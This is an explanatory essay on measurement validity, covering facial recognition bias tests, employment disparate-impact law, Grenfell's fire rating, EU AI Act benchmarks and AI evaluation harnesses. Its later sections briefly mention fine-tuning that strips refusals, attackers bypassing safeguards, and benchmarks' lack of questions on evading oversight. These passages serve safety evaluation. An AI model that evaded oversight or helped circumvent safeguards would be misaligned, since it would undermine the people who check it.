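To show that two groups are alike, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, then calculates a confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if the whole interval falls inside the margin. A small study produces a wide interval and so fails this test, although it would easily produce "no significant difference". The drawback is that someone has to choose the margin and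 defend it.

### The test of London's cameras

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the NPL's test of NeoFace, the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The NPL recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, with some police cadets to cover the under-18s. In July and August 2022, the recruits mixed with the public at five real deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff, and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times.

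None of the participants was on the police watchlist. Afterwards the testers ran the video against a much longer list of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and White groups. Any match between a participant and one of these photographs was false. A longer list produces more false matches and therefore more data. Mansfield then scaled the results down, assuming that a list one-tenth as long produces about one-tenth as many false matches.

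Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches, but it also makes the software miss more people who really are on the list.

| Threshold | Correct recognitions | Passes with a false match | People falsely matched (Asian, Black, White) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8, 22, 3 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 4, 3, 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

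About 132,000 members of the public walked past during the deployments, but the testers disregarded their matches because they could not tell which were correct. The zero result at 0.64 therefore comes only from 4,000 passes by about 400 people.

Mansfield counted the system as equitable if it met any one of three criteria: performance did not vary between groups, the variation was not statistically significant, or the variation made no practical difference in operation. At a threshold of 0.56, Black people were overrepresented among the false matches by a statistically significant amount. At 0.60 the imbalance was not statistically significant, so the system met the second criterion. At 0.64 there were no false matches, so it met the first.

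The first two criteria are easier to meet with less data. If the testers had recruited 40 people instead of 405, they would have had about an even chance of seeing no false match at 0.60, which would have met the first criterion. The third criterion is closer to an equivalence test, but Mansfield gives no numerical threshold for "inconsequential".

The result at 0.60 depends on seven people. Suppose Black passers-by were twice as likely as everyone else to trigger a false match. Black participants made 29% of the passes, so they would account for about 45% of the false matches. The excess would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level only if at least five of the seven were Black. That would happen about 15% of the time, so the study would probably have missed even a doubled risk.

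A different grouping suggests the opposite. None of the seven was White, although White participants made 45% of the passes. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance of that would be 0.55 to the seventh power, or about 1.5%. Choosing this comparison after seeing the data makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and seven cases are too few to support a confident conclusion either way.

At a threshold of 0.60, the software correctly recognised Black women on 83% of their passes on average, against 90% for the other groups. The p-value was 0.051, just above the cut-off, so Mansfield classed recognition as equitable across ethnicity and gender. The published averages and test statistic give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about zero to about 14 percentage points, so an evaluator who had set a margin of 5 points could not have claimed equivalence.

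### The police's reading and Fussey's objection

The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* states that there are settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". The wording is awkward, but it describes the results fairly. Some police claims have gone further. In The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025), Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, first said there was no statistically significant bias at a setting of 0.64. She then said the findings showed the force what level to use "to avoid bias", as if failing to detect a difference meant there was none.

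Big Brother Watch (2023) overstated the same results in the other direction, saying they confirmed "significant race and sex biases" in live facial recognition. The difference by race was significant at low thresholds, but at 0.56 the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men, and the gap in correct recognition between men and women was not significant either.

Pete Fussey, a professor who led an independent academic review of police facial recognition, told the newspaper that the force was making universal claims from seven false matches. He also said that false matches "were not actually assessed" at 0.64. This is not literally correct, because the testers did run the software at that threshold, but they found no false matches, so they had no ethnic breakdown to examine. His criticism of the evidence is sound, though it does not show that the system is biased at 0.64.

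Another part of the 2023 study suggests that the true error rate at 0.64 is above zero. The testers used NeoFace to search still photographs of the participants against the custody pictures. In about 3,900 searches, one Black woman scored above 0.64 against a photograph of someone else.

Under the rule of three, zero false matches in the live test's 4,000 passes is compatible with a false match rate of up to about 1 in 1,300 against the long list, or about 1 in 24,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. Mansfield gives nearly the same figure for the smaller list, less than 0.004%. For Black participants alone, with about 1,160 passes, the limit for the smaller list is about 1 in 7,000.

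Even these limits are too low, because the passes were not independent. With the looser face detection at 0.60, twelve false matches came from seven people, so some faces are more prone to error than others. If each person always produced the same result, the test would amount to 405 trials, and the limit for a 10,000-image watchlist would be about 1 in 2,400.

### Three million faces

The force's record on the street is better than any of these limits. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* reports 10 false alerts among more than 3 million faces in the 12 months to September 2025. A rate of 1 in 24,000 would have produced about 125. Checking the crowd against a watchlist of ordinary size would not have lowered the limit much. Even if all 132,000 passers-by had passed without a false match, the rate could still have been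 about 1 in 44,000, or 68 false alerts in 3 million scans.

The operational record is therefore much stronger evidence of the overall error rate than the laboratory's test. Ten errors in 3 million scans rule out, at the same confidence, any rate above about 1 in 177,000. However, a false alert enters the record only if an officer discovers the mistake, whereas the testers knew who every participant was. The published figures also vary. The Guardian gave the force's rate since 2024 as one in 33,000, and the Metropolitan Police later reported 12 false alerts in a year, not 10.

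The record is less reassuring about equal treatment. According to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and said the imbalances were "not statistically significant".

An ordinary two-sided test would find eight Black people among ten false alerts statistically significant unless Black people made up at least 44% of those scanned. That is far above their share of London's population, though the police choose where to put the cameras and the crowds there may differ. The watchlist also matters, because most false matches pair people from the same demographic group. A list with many Black faces will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Even if the result is not significant, ten false alerts are too few to show that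 the software treats all groups equally.

If a fifth of the faces were Black, the risk of a false alert would be about 1 in 75,000 per scan for Black people and 1 in 1.2 million for everyone else. The system would pass an equivalence test with a margin of one extra false alert per 10,000 scans, but it would fail one that allowed no group to face double the risk of another, because the risk for Black people is 16 times as high. The force could argue that the difference is inconsequential because false alerts are so rare, and Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* says that officers stopped only six of the ten people, each for under five minutes. But the force couldn't use statistics alone to show which margin is right.

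### A second police algorithm

British police also search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, for people whose faces appear in CCTV or phone footage. These searches use a different algorithm, made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of that algorithm with photographs of 401 people from the 2022 study. The table gives the share of searches that wrongly returned someone when the person in the photograph was not in the reference set.

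| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm met the laboratory's first criterion for equitability because it produced no false matches. At 0.85, the testers considered the differences between groups too small to count as significant. At 0.80, the false-match rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for White people, and the difference was highly significant.

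The good result at a threshold of 0.90 was little help, because the police were apparently using a lower one. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published on 4 December, reports that at the operational setting the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches when the database contains that person's photograph. In the laboratory's results, the rate was that high at a threshold of about 0.80 but only 92% at 0.90. The Home Office acknowledged that at the operational setting the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

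The people most at risk from searches like these are those whose custody photographs the algorithm wrongly returns, since police might treat them as suspects. Trained staff and an investigating officer check every possible match. DIGIT reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners knew of no individual case of harm, but said this was "more by luck than design".

The laboratory also noticed that raising the threshold made false matches rarer for every group but increased the relative imbalance between groups. If NeoFace behaves the same way, setting the threshold at 0.64 reduces everyone's risk of a false alert without making the risk equal across groups.

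The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, made by Idemia. Its *Summary* (2025) of the test says the algorithm has settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". Without a margin and a confidence interval, a reader can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has also tested Corsight's live system with the 2022 data. Testing more algorithms on the same 400 or so people compares the products fairly, but it doesn't make any test better at finding small differences between groups.

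### A laboratory trial with nine successes

Inconclusive results are just as easy to misread in research on dangerous AI capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

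The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. A developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant uplift (the researchers' term for the help AI gives), but that would not show that the models are safe in this respect.

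The researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power. The tasks were much harder than expected. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The null result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. A trial like this finds no significant effect about 95% of the time if AI makes no difference, and 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should put the chance of no effect at about 60%, almost the same as after a pass on the lenient test above.

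Most of the trial's other evidence favours a modest effect. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though that difference also narrowly missed significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the earlier interval only by coincidence.

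The interval includes both 1 and 2, so the trial doesn't prove that AI helps, but it doesn't rule out a doubling either. The researchers caution against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. A new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from such a low starting point.

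## Whether the thing measured is what the standard requires

A larger sample makes a result more precise, but it can't make a test valid if the test measures something other than what the standard requires. The test may measure a proxy, which is easier to measure than the required property and usually, but not always, accompanies it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a set of airline-booking tasks for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. The scorer compared the final booking records with the correct ones, and in many tasks the correct outcome was to change nothing. A test can also cover only part of the property, as a driving test would if examiners held it only in daylight. And it can combine several results into a total or an average, so that a good result makes up for a bad one. All of these problems have come up in American employment law.

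### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that this ban covers hiring tests that appear neutral but disproportionately exclude one group, unless the employer shows that the tests are related to the job. Lawyers call this effect disparate impact, and an employer can be liable for it without intending to discriminate.

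In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines that include a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the current text of the guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants, the women's ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, which is below the threshold. If it hires 50 of the women, the ratio is 0.83, which is normally acceptable.

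An acceptable ratio doesn't establish that the employer complied. Under the same guidelines, a smaller difference in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. Suppose the employer's advertisements discourage most women from applying, so that only ten apply and six are hired. Selection rates are based only on people who apply, so the women's rate is 60%, the same as the men's, and the ratio is 1.0.

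A poor ratio doesn't prove a violation either. It may reflect small numbers, and even a real difference is lawful if the employer can justify the test. The guidelines accept three kinds of study as justification. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict job performance. A content study shows that the test fairly samples the work, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait that matters in the job. Caban recommends judging AI benchmarks by the same three ideas, though developers rarely check them in this way.

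### A good total and a bad step

In *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an employer can rely on its overall figures. Winnie Teal and three colleagues, all Black, had worked for almost two years as provisional supervisors in a Connecticut welfare agency. To keep the posts, they had to pass a written exam. The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the exam's effect on Black candidates, whose average score was lower. All four women failed, and they sued.

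About a month before the trial, the state chose whom to promote from among the people who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, their seniority. It then used what an appeal court described as an affirmative-action programme, though the state disputed that label.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
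|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the exam | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that the last row, which lawyers call the bottom line, was a complete defence. The Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Brennan relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids employers to classify employees in ways that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities. Teal lost her opportunity at the exam, and she didn't get it back when the state promoted eleven other Black candidates.

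The Court did not find the exam unlawful, and Connecticut could still win by showing that the exam measured skills a supervisor needs. The state had to show this because the law, as Brennan read it, protected each candidate at each step, and the state's bottom line, though accurate, measured only how the whole process treated each group.

Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused two kinds of discrimination claim. In a claim of deliberate discrimination, an employee shows what the employer did to her. Teal inferred from group figures that because the exam had held back Black candidates as a group, it had probably held her back too. Powell argued that if she could use the group's figures for the exam, the state should be allowed to answer with the group's figures for the whole process. Those figures showed no harm to the group, and most lower courts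 that had considered the question shared his view that this defeated the claim.

Powell also warned that the ruling might push employers towards quotas, or lead them to merge the exam score into one overall decision. An employer that merged the score could use the same exam with much the same effect, but a court would have no separate pass rate to examine. Congress addressed part of this problem in 1991. A claimant must now identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but can challenge the process as a whole if its elements can't be separated for analysis.

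Federal agencies had already taken a middle course. Under the guidelines, they usually don't act against one step in a process if the overall result shows no adverse impact. Brennan pointed out that the agencies had described this as an enforcement policy and had said that a rejected candidate could still sue. An employer could therefore avoid action by the EEOC and still lose a lawsuit brought by someone like Teal.

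### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars an employer from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, including the impact ratios, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratios are based on each group's selection rate. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules instead use the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

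A ratio based on the median score can look reassuring even when the tool has a large effect. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The published ratio for women is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, then 7% of the men and 3% of the women get an interview. The ratio for interviews is 0.03 ÷ 0.07, or 0.43.

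The required ratios and the federal guidelines leave out age and disability, even though federal and city laws forbid discrimination on both grounds. An auditor may also omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can remove the smallest racial groups from the comparison.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has still met the duty to audit. Even a ratio of 1.0 does not show that the tool is lawful. The law expressly preserves candidates' right to sue. In a lawsuit, the judge would consider how the employer used the tool for the job in question, whereas the auditor may have combined data from several employers. If the tool excluded one group disproportionately, the employer would have to show that the tool was related to the job, and the audit contains no evidence about that.

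The EEOC took a similar view of vendors' evidence in its May 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools, issued before a change in federal policy. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers*, an employer was responsible for any adverse impact of a tool it bought and could not rely on the vendor's own studies or predictions.

### Mobley v. Workday and the change in federal policy

The omission of age matters in the best-known lawsuit over automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and, according to his complaint, was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday itself in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

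In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither order decided whether the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage, which Workday denies. A New York bias audit could report perfect ratios for every category of race and sex and still contain no evidence about the age claim.

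While the case has continued, the federal government has turned against the theory behind it. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines conflict with Title VII and raise serious constitutional problems, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intentions. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the Office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job, and would make claimants prove that a specific practice caused the disparity. The EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

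On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. These probably include the advice on identifying adverse impact, where the four-fifths rule appears, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The agency planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. On 28 October its commissioners also voted to withdraw guidance on job applicants' criminal records. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) describes this as a further retreat from disparate impact.

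The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* points out, so employers can still be liable. It also does not address the separate age discrimination statute, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*. Mobley's collective action rests on that statute.

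If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, employers will lose an official measure but still have the duty it was meant to help them meet. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says they would also lose a safe harbour, the protection they gained by validating their tests as the guidelines describe. It suggests that employers keep analysing their workforce data and retaining their validation records, because applicants can still sue.

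### Class 0 at Grenfell Tower

Measuring the wrong property contributed to the Grenfell Tower disaster. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread up the outside of the tower, a block of flats in west London, and 72 people died. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the building with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. A certificate issued in 2008 stated that the panels could be regarded as having a "Class 0" surface.

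Class 0 was a British rating for how a material reacts to fire. A material could earn it by being barely combustible throughout, or by doing well in two small laboratory tests. One measured how far flames spread across the face of a sample less than a metre long, and the other measured how much heat a smaller sample gave off inside a box. In tests like these, a panel's metal face can shield its plastic core. But on a building, fire can reach the core through edges and joints, and can also spread through the cavity behind the panels.

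The Building Regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", taking account of the building's height, use and position. Whether a wall does so depends on everything in it, including the insulation, the cavities and how the parts fit together. But official guidance used Class 0 as a standard for the outer surfaces of tall buildings, and many people in the industry came to treat the rating as evidence that a panel was suitable for such buildings.

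The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that Class 0 was not an appropriate basis for judging how panels would behave in a fire on an external wall. A large-scale test in 2001 had given the government a strong warning when panels with the same kind of core burned violently, but officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance. The inquiry had found in 2019 that Grenfell's walls did not comply with the regulation.

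The guidance also allowed builders to rely on a large-scale test of a complete wall, which was much closer to what the regulation required. The rating was one of many causes of the disaster. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had been dishonest about their products. The government removed Class 0 from the guidance in March 2025.

### Turning the EU AI Act into benchmarks

The EU AI Act also sets requirements in general terms, and researchers have looked for benchmarks to match them. The most developed attempt is COMPL-AI, published in 2024 by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. It derives eighteen technical requirements for language models from six groups of principles, and links twelve of the requirements to public benchmarks.

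The other six requirements have no benchmark score. They include explainability and corrigibility (whether people can correct or stop the system), for which researchers have no agreed technical definition. A model could get full marks on every COMPL-AI benchmark with a third of the requirements still unmeasured. The list of eighteen is itself an interpretation of the Act. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) notes that COMPL-AI's authors state that it is not official software for auditing legal compliance.

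*Bench-2-CoP* found that widely used benchmarks had no questions on three capabilities linked to loss of control. The study covered five benchmarks that five large AI developers commonly report in their public documents, plus Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. It compared the questions with the thirteen capabilities and nine tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

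Experts labelled 597 of the questions. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, to sort all 194,955 questions. Corrected for chance, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Apart from the capabilities with no questions at all, the model found five questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 on offensive hacking. Some of the large counts are just as uninformative:

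| Category | Questions counted | What most of them test |
|---|---|---|
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | Text questions that describe something visual, such as a geometry diagram |
| Hallucination, in the MMLU benchmark | 88,648 | Factual knowledge, with each wrong answer treated as an invention |
| Conflict with human intentions or values | 813 | Knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams |

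A model can fail a history question because it doesn't know the date, which is different from making up a source in a legal memo. It can also describe Kant's ethics correctly without following it.

Adding categories together hides these weaknesses. *Bench-2-CoP* reports that the benchmarks give 88% coverage to the risk of harmful manipulation. The figure represents 171,846 questions, but only 642 of them concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. Most of the rest concern hallucination and bias, which the researchers chose to count as parts of the risk. The total may also count some questions twice, because a question can belong to several categories.

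The finding of zero questions is plausible, since most of these benchmarks resemble written exams, which are a poor way to find out whether a model evades oversight. But the finding depends partly on which benchmarks the researchers included. They left out coding benchmarks, which have some bearing on whether a model could do AI research, and SecureBio, a biology benchmark listed in their own survey as used by OpenAI and Anthropic.

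The check against the experts' labels is weakest for rare categories. If none of the 597 questions concerned the evasion of oversight, the researchers could not tell whether Gemini would recognise one that did. The 115,700 questions counted for MMLU match the size of the full download, which is mostly practice material and has only about 14,000 test questions. Without the practice material, the totals would be much smaller, but the gaps would remain.

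### A bank's dashboard

VERA, which researchers at the French bank BNP Paribas and Dalhousie University described in October 2026, is a dashboard for staff who have to approve AI models but can't read raw test files. A reviewer chooses a model, runs public benchmarks and gets a score for each requirement that COMPL-AI can measure. Quériaux and colleagues call the scores technical proxies, not legal conclusions. They tried the dashboard on four openly available models, using five of the twelve measurable requirements. Four of the five make up an overall score out of 100:

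| Requirement (weight) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience (35%) | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Toxicity (25%) | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Privacy (20%) | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Robustness (20%) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Overall score | 66.4 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 67.0 |

Every model has the same privacy score because VERA scans the same 230 invented banking documents for personal details instead of testing the model. Every model also has a perfect robustness score because VERA used a simpler substitute for the full test, which the researchers' setup for running the models didn't support. VERA marked the simpler test as a substitute. These two scores contribute about 35 points to each model's overall score, more than half the total.

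The overall score also hides the weakest result, much as Connecticut's bottom line hid the exam. The dashboard divides scores into three bands, at 40 and 70. All four models are in the middle band overall, but three score below 0.40 on cyber resilience. A model with perfect scores on everything else could reach the top band with just 0.15 on cyber resilience.

VERA lists the weakest requirements first, below the overall score. In a trial with ten people, nine of them AI researchers, nine correctly counted the requirements in each band using VERA, compared with one using the raw files. However, only three correctly counted the benchmarks behind the results using VERA, compared with seven using the raw files. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain some of the improvement in counting requirements. Nobody in the trial was identifiably from the compliance and risk teams that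 VERA is for.

VERA also measures environmental impact, which COMPL-AI assesses with a form. VERA records the electricity used by the evaluation, which for Llama was 0.0169 kilowatt-hours, but the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy consumption of the model itself. The bank can't measure the energy another company used in training, as Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge, so the dashboard records what the bank can observe.

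### The case for imperfect measures

Every practical measure of fairness or safety leaves something out, and the alternative is often no measurement at all. Caban argues that scores for AI agents are less valid than people assume, but says that evaluating agents is not worthless.

An incomplete measure can still expose a failure. In *Teal*, a ratio of 0.68 was enough to make Connecticut justify its exam. The ratio didn't have to prove the exam unlawful or cover age and disability. Similarly, a cyber resilience score of 0.25 gives a bank's reviewer good reason to examine the failed tests before approving Qwen, even if the privacy score is useless for judging the model.

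Shared measures also allow comparisons. An employer could hardly compare two hiring programs if each vendor chose its own definition of fairness. New York's rules at least prescribe the same calculations. A number is also easier to plan around than a phrase such as "adequately resist". But people may aim for the number and neglect the requirement, especially when official guidance encourages them to.

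Comparisons are useful only while the test can still tell systems apart. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models a question as most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI systems, and less informative as they outgrow it or train on it. Coarse scoring can also hide differences. On VERA's capability requirement, which doesn't count towards the overall score, three of the four models tie at 0.800 because each passed four of five benchmarks. They would tie even if one had passed comfortably and another only just.

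Reports can preserve much of the value of results by showing each part and identifying what nobody measured. VERA sends explainability and corrigibility to named human reviewers. For three other requirements without benchmarks, staff complete written declarations. The dashboard labels all five as attestations, so a manager deciding whether to approve a model can see which of the eighteen requirements have test results and which depend on someone's judgment.

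## Whether the tested system is the system in use

A bank that approves a language model because of its benchmark scores will rarely use the model in the form that was tested. The bank may write its own instructions, connect the model to customer records, filter its answers and switch to the developer's next version a few months later. Even if the scores were reliable and measured the right property, they were measured on a different system than the one the bank uses.

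An AI evaluation tests a configuration, which consists of a particular version of a model, its instructions, tools and safeguards, a computing limit, and the environment it works in. A program called a harness connects these parts. It gives the model the task, carries out the model's actions, and controls how much of the model's earlier work is included in its input.

### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

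With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
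| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. But the gap remains when both harnesses use the same level, at 36 points on the maximum setting and 80 on the low one. If a contract required a score of 80%, Astra would fail at every level with the Standard harness and pass at every level with the Provider Adapter.

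OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this result.

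Neither harness gives a model's true score. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it puts every company's model behind the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The Provider Adapter result better indicates how Astra will perform in those products. A firm whose own software throws away the model's reasoning should expect a score closer to the Standard result.

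### What can change after the test

Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. If a pass means that the model can do something useful, a buyer should check that the evaluators' set-up was no better than the buyer's own. If a pass means that the model can't do something dangerous, it relies on a rule-out argument, which infers from failed test tasks that the model lacks the ability. That argument is only as good as the elicitation, because someone else may get more out of the model than the evaluators did. For example, an evaluator who tried Astra only with the Standard harness at low effort would have seen a score of 17.5% and could easily have concluded that it was bad at such games.

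Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model, while people who want to misuse it after its release have no deadline. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

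Users can also add tools. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, which it used to build planners and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes the model itself, and an attacker can use it to make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer's update may also change the model's behaviour, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend.

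The users can also differ from those in the test. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria with customers simulated by language models. The AI agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers were also politer than real ones and asked more questions. Agents served speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) less successfully than speakers of Standard American English, so a shop with many AAVE speakers among its customers could get worse results than the test predicted, even with the same software.

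### Before and after safeguards

An evaluator can test a model with its safeguards on or off, such as training that leads the model to refuse dangerous requests or a separate classifier that blocks them. Testing with the safeguards off measures how much harm the model could help someone do if the safeguards failed, while testing with them on measures how well they work against the requests that the evaluator tried. A good result with the safeguards on could mean that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or that it has the knowledge and refuses to share it.

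In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models' knowledge and compliance separately. They first measured knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, using questions mild enough not to set off the safeguards. Then they rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests met |
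|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 was similar to Claude and Gemini in its refusals, but it had more knowledge, so it would be more useful to an attacker who bypassed those refusals or who stole the model and retrained it. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 appeared safe to release through a service OpenAI controls, provided the company kept the model itself secure. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute for a proper test of what the models could do.

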